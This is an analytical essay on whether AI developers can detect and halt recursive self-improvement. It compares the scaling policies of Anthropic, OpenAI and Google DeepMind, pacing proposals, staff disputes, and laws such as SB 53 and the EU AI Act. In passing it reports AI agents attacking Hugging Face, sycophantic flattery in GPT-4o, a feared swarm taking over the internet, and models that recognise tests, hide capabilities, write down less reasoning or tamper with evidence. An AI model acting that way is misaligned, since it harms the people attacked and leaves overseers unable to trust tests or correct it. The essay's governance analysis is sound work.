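2. The developer notices them quickly.
3. It can stop, and it will stop even when stopping is expensive.
4. People outside the company can check the other three.

To stop in time, a company must both notice the warning signs early enough and be willing to act on them.

### How much time a warning gives

If capability doubles every $T$ months, and a company needs $d$ months to notice a warning sign and act on it, capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

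$$2^{d/T}$$

During a three-month delay, capability grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every four months and 2.8 if it doubles every two. Whether it stays below the dangerous level during that time depends on how early the sign appeared. The table covers the case where the sign appeared at a quarter of the dangerous level, which is two doublings away.

| Capability doubles every | Growth during a three-month delay | Time from warning to danger | Time left for repairs |
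|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 4 months | 1 month |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 months | None |

The second row has half the first row's time to danger but only a fifth of its time for repairs, because the delay stays the same. To keep five months for repairs at the faster pace, the company would need a sign four doublings ahead, at a sixteenth of the dangerous level, when signs are easy to mistake for noise.

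OpenAI's delays have ranged from two days, for the flattery in GPT-4o, to almost eight weeks, for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A capability that doubles every two months would nearly double in eight weeks.

### How Anthropic defines its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, sets a capability threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

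- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI helped much.
- The automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

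Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If more computation and better methods each normally triple effective compute every year, together they increase it ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

In July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace doesn't meet the threshold, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be. A company that had used up its easy ideas could therefore depend on AI for nearly all its progress without meeting the threshold. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway growth, but it makes the threshold a poor test of whether people still understand the work.

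Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert reviews. Another goal was to find more ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal for safeguards against biological weapons in October, nearly three months early.

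None of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that no state-backed thief, malicious employee (including the chief executive) or model with dangerous goals is likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also warns that AI may by then have produced much of the evidence and could have tampered with it. It says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

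### The February change and the November declaration

Anthropic used to promise more. In 2024 it described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The first promise lapses once Anthropic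 no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to hurry. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research group on AI governance, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The post adds that it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that policy changes in general should not be hard. That is reasonable, but a promise that a company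 can revise is mainly evidence of its current intentions, and the third condition concerns what it will do later, under pressure.

The first real test came in the autumn, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, but did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner found no separate announcement. In a document dated 9 November and published with its newest model, Anthropic said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

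Both statements can be true, but together they make Anthropic's duties hard to work out. Its promises to delay apply when it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the threshold. The declaration suggests such a model is coming but doesn't say how soon. The filing says only that the company is evaluating the implications.

Anthropic still deserves credit for acting on expectations, because waiting for benchmark trends would have taken longer. Its regular reports are also slow, since it publishes them every three to six months. A capability that doubles every two months grows by a factor of 2.8 to 8 in that time.

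### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for self-improvement. At the lower one, a model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and OpenAI must tighten its security. At the upper one, a model either outdoes human research scientists or, for several months, produces each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

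The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It calls for stronger security and for a review of the safety argument before large-scale use, including use inside the company.

OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of the three, but it applies very late. A company moving twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. None of the three companies makes an unconditional promise to stop, because each leaves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, and Google DeepMind writes that its adoption of the framework may depend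 on whether others adopt similar ones.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

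His plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

Support for slowing down can mean very different things. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed an earlier letter on pacing. Ball says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

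At the end of November, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

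This kind of wait sets a minimum generation time, so its effect depends on how fast the loop already runs. The last column shows the maximum number of generations per year if the research itself took no time.

| Wait | Added to a six-month cycle (%) | Added to a one-month cycle (%) | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8 | 47 | 26 |
| 60 days | 33 | 200 | 6 |
| 90 days | 49 | 300 | 4 |

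The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations might be enough for AI to reach a decisive level, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

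He is right that two weeks makes little difference at the present pace. Older models can also continue the research during the wait. But the rule would slow a very fast loop considerably, and Amodei himself calls it a small first step and an experiment. Two weeks would have been long enough to catch the flattery in GPT-4o, but not to cover the eight weeks OpenAI needed in the summer. A 60-day wait would have just covered them.

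The six-week delay is better evidence of willingness, because it sets Anthropic back while its rivals keep working. Its business plans are evidence against that willingness. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the plan, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, and that most of the slowdown has to be industry-wide or not happen at all.

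### The disputes of autumn 2026

On 18 November, the non-profit Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its pause commitments. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted over 1,000 within a week.

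The charge fits Anthropic's own filings fairly well. A company that believes someone will build the technology anyway can consistently warn about it while racing to build it, so the charge doesn't prove bad faith. But such a company will probably keep racing as long as it has rivals, so its warnings are poor evidence that it would stop. The signatories also ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so their agreement about Anthropic doesn't mean they agree about what to do.

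On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

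Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigation, and both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. Either way, the case matters for the fourth condition, because evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, who may now be more careful about what they say. In its policy, Anthropic promises to protect staff who report violations of the policy. That promise might not help someone whose employer says the offence was mishandling information.

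### Control without prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that safety has to rest on forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it over the world. A company can limit that power without knowing what the system will try to do. It can give each system only the access its task needs, monitor what it does, build in automatic cut-offs and have people audit the results. Since nobody can predict how AI will develop, they also favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from many different failures. They expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to learn.

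The Hugging Face attack supports much of this. Nobody had predicted what the agents would do, but OpenAI would probably have caught them in time if it had applied the monitoring it already used elsewhere.

The expectation that AI will be adopted slowly fits AI research less well than it fits fields such as medicine. A hospital can wait years for evidence that a system is reliable, whereas an AI company can use a new model to help build its successor the day training ends. This work requires broad access to code, computers and training data, so the company can't restrict the model much without losing the speed it wants. Monitoring remains useful, but it has to keep up with models that recognise tests and write down less of their reasoning. A company that can't predict how self-improvement will go can therefore control it only by accepting a slower pace.

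### The case for letting them proceed

Someone who trusts the developers can point to their decent record of fixing problems. Companies have mostly released stronger models in steps, and they could fix the faults that came to light. OpenAI tightened its rules after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic let METR publish criticism based on its internal data. Very few industries invite that kind of criticism. Safety researchers also need strong models to study, as Amodei argues, and a developer that stopped could no longer supply them.

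A developer may also argue that it should proceed because a less careful rival would otherwise build very powerful AI first. In a hypothetical example, a careful company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it gets there first, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If one of them will certainly get there, the careful company halves the risk by staying ahead. This argument is sound only if racing doesn't make the careful company careless. If hurrying raises its risk to 18 percent, staying ahead lowers the risk by only two percentage points. An agreement that let both companies take their time might lower it to 5 percent. Every company can also convince itself that it is the careful one. Ord points out that self-improvement would worsen these problems by turning a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in capability, which would raise the stakes of being first.

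### The case against

The people who decide whether to proceed stand to gain a great deal if they do. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument about rivals. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect a majority of the board, and the company has a legal duty to balance profit against its public mission. These are real safeguards, and most companies have fewer. But a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

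Outsiders can't see the evidence that matters most. Anthropic based its declaration partly on what it expected of future models, but it redacted material from METR's assessment, including its forecasts for those models. Its policy requires an outside review when a report on a model past the threshold leaves out something important, and the reviewers must see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold because of the law or its legal rights. That would be a considerable improvement, though the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

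The record of repair is least reassuring about errors that nobody can repair, such as the theft of a model's weights. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) rightly insist that critics have to argue for irreversibility separately, because people may be able to recover even from an enormous disaster. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, for instance, could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and still be reversible. But developers have to make a case too, because years of successful repairs provide little evidence about a new kind of fault that would first appear in a model strong enough to prevent the repair.

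### Speed limits, pauses, audits and laws

A limit on how fast capability may rise would be the obvious remedy, but nobody yet knows how to measure compliance. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration vary so much by method that a company with a legal limit of 1.5 could find a defensible method that put it under the limit. Waiting periods are easier to enforce, because an inspector can use logs to check when training ended and when a model began doing research. But they would still need a rule for companies that keep improving one model and never clearly finish training it.

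Enforced pauses at set capability levels would match the danger more closely than a fixed wait, but they depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. A pause also needs a condition for ending it, or a company will wait and then continue as before. The condition could be a safety argument that outside experts accept, similar to the one Anthropic recommends for the industry.

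Embedded evaluators could make any of these rules enforceable, since they would see problems as they arise instead of in a report months later. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. His voluntary version lacks those supervisors' authority, since a bank can't send them away or refuse their requests for documents. In his second essay, he calls for legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Legislation may be necessary even if every company is willing, because some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without the government's support.

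Existing law regulates internal models only lightly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's emergency office summaries of their risk assessments of internal use. They must also report certain serious incidents within 15 days. Fines are up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for these companies. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients.

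The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided that no outside product depends on them and they don't affect people's rights. A model that a company uses only internally to build its next one could therefore be exempt. California's SB 53 does cover such a model, but it doesn't give the state power to make the company wait.
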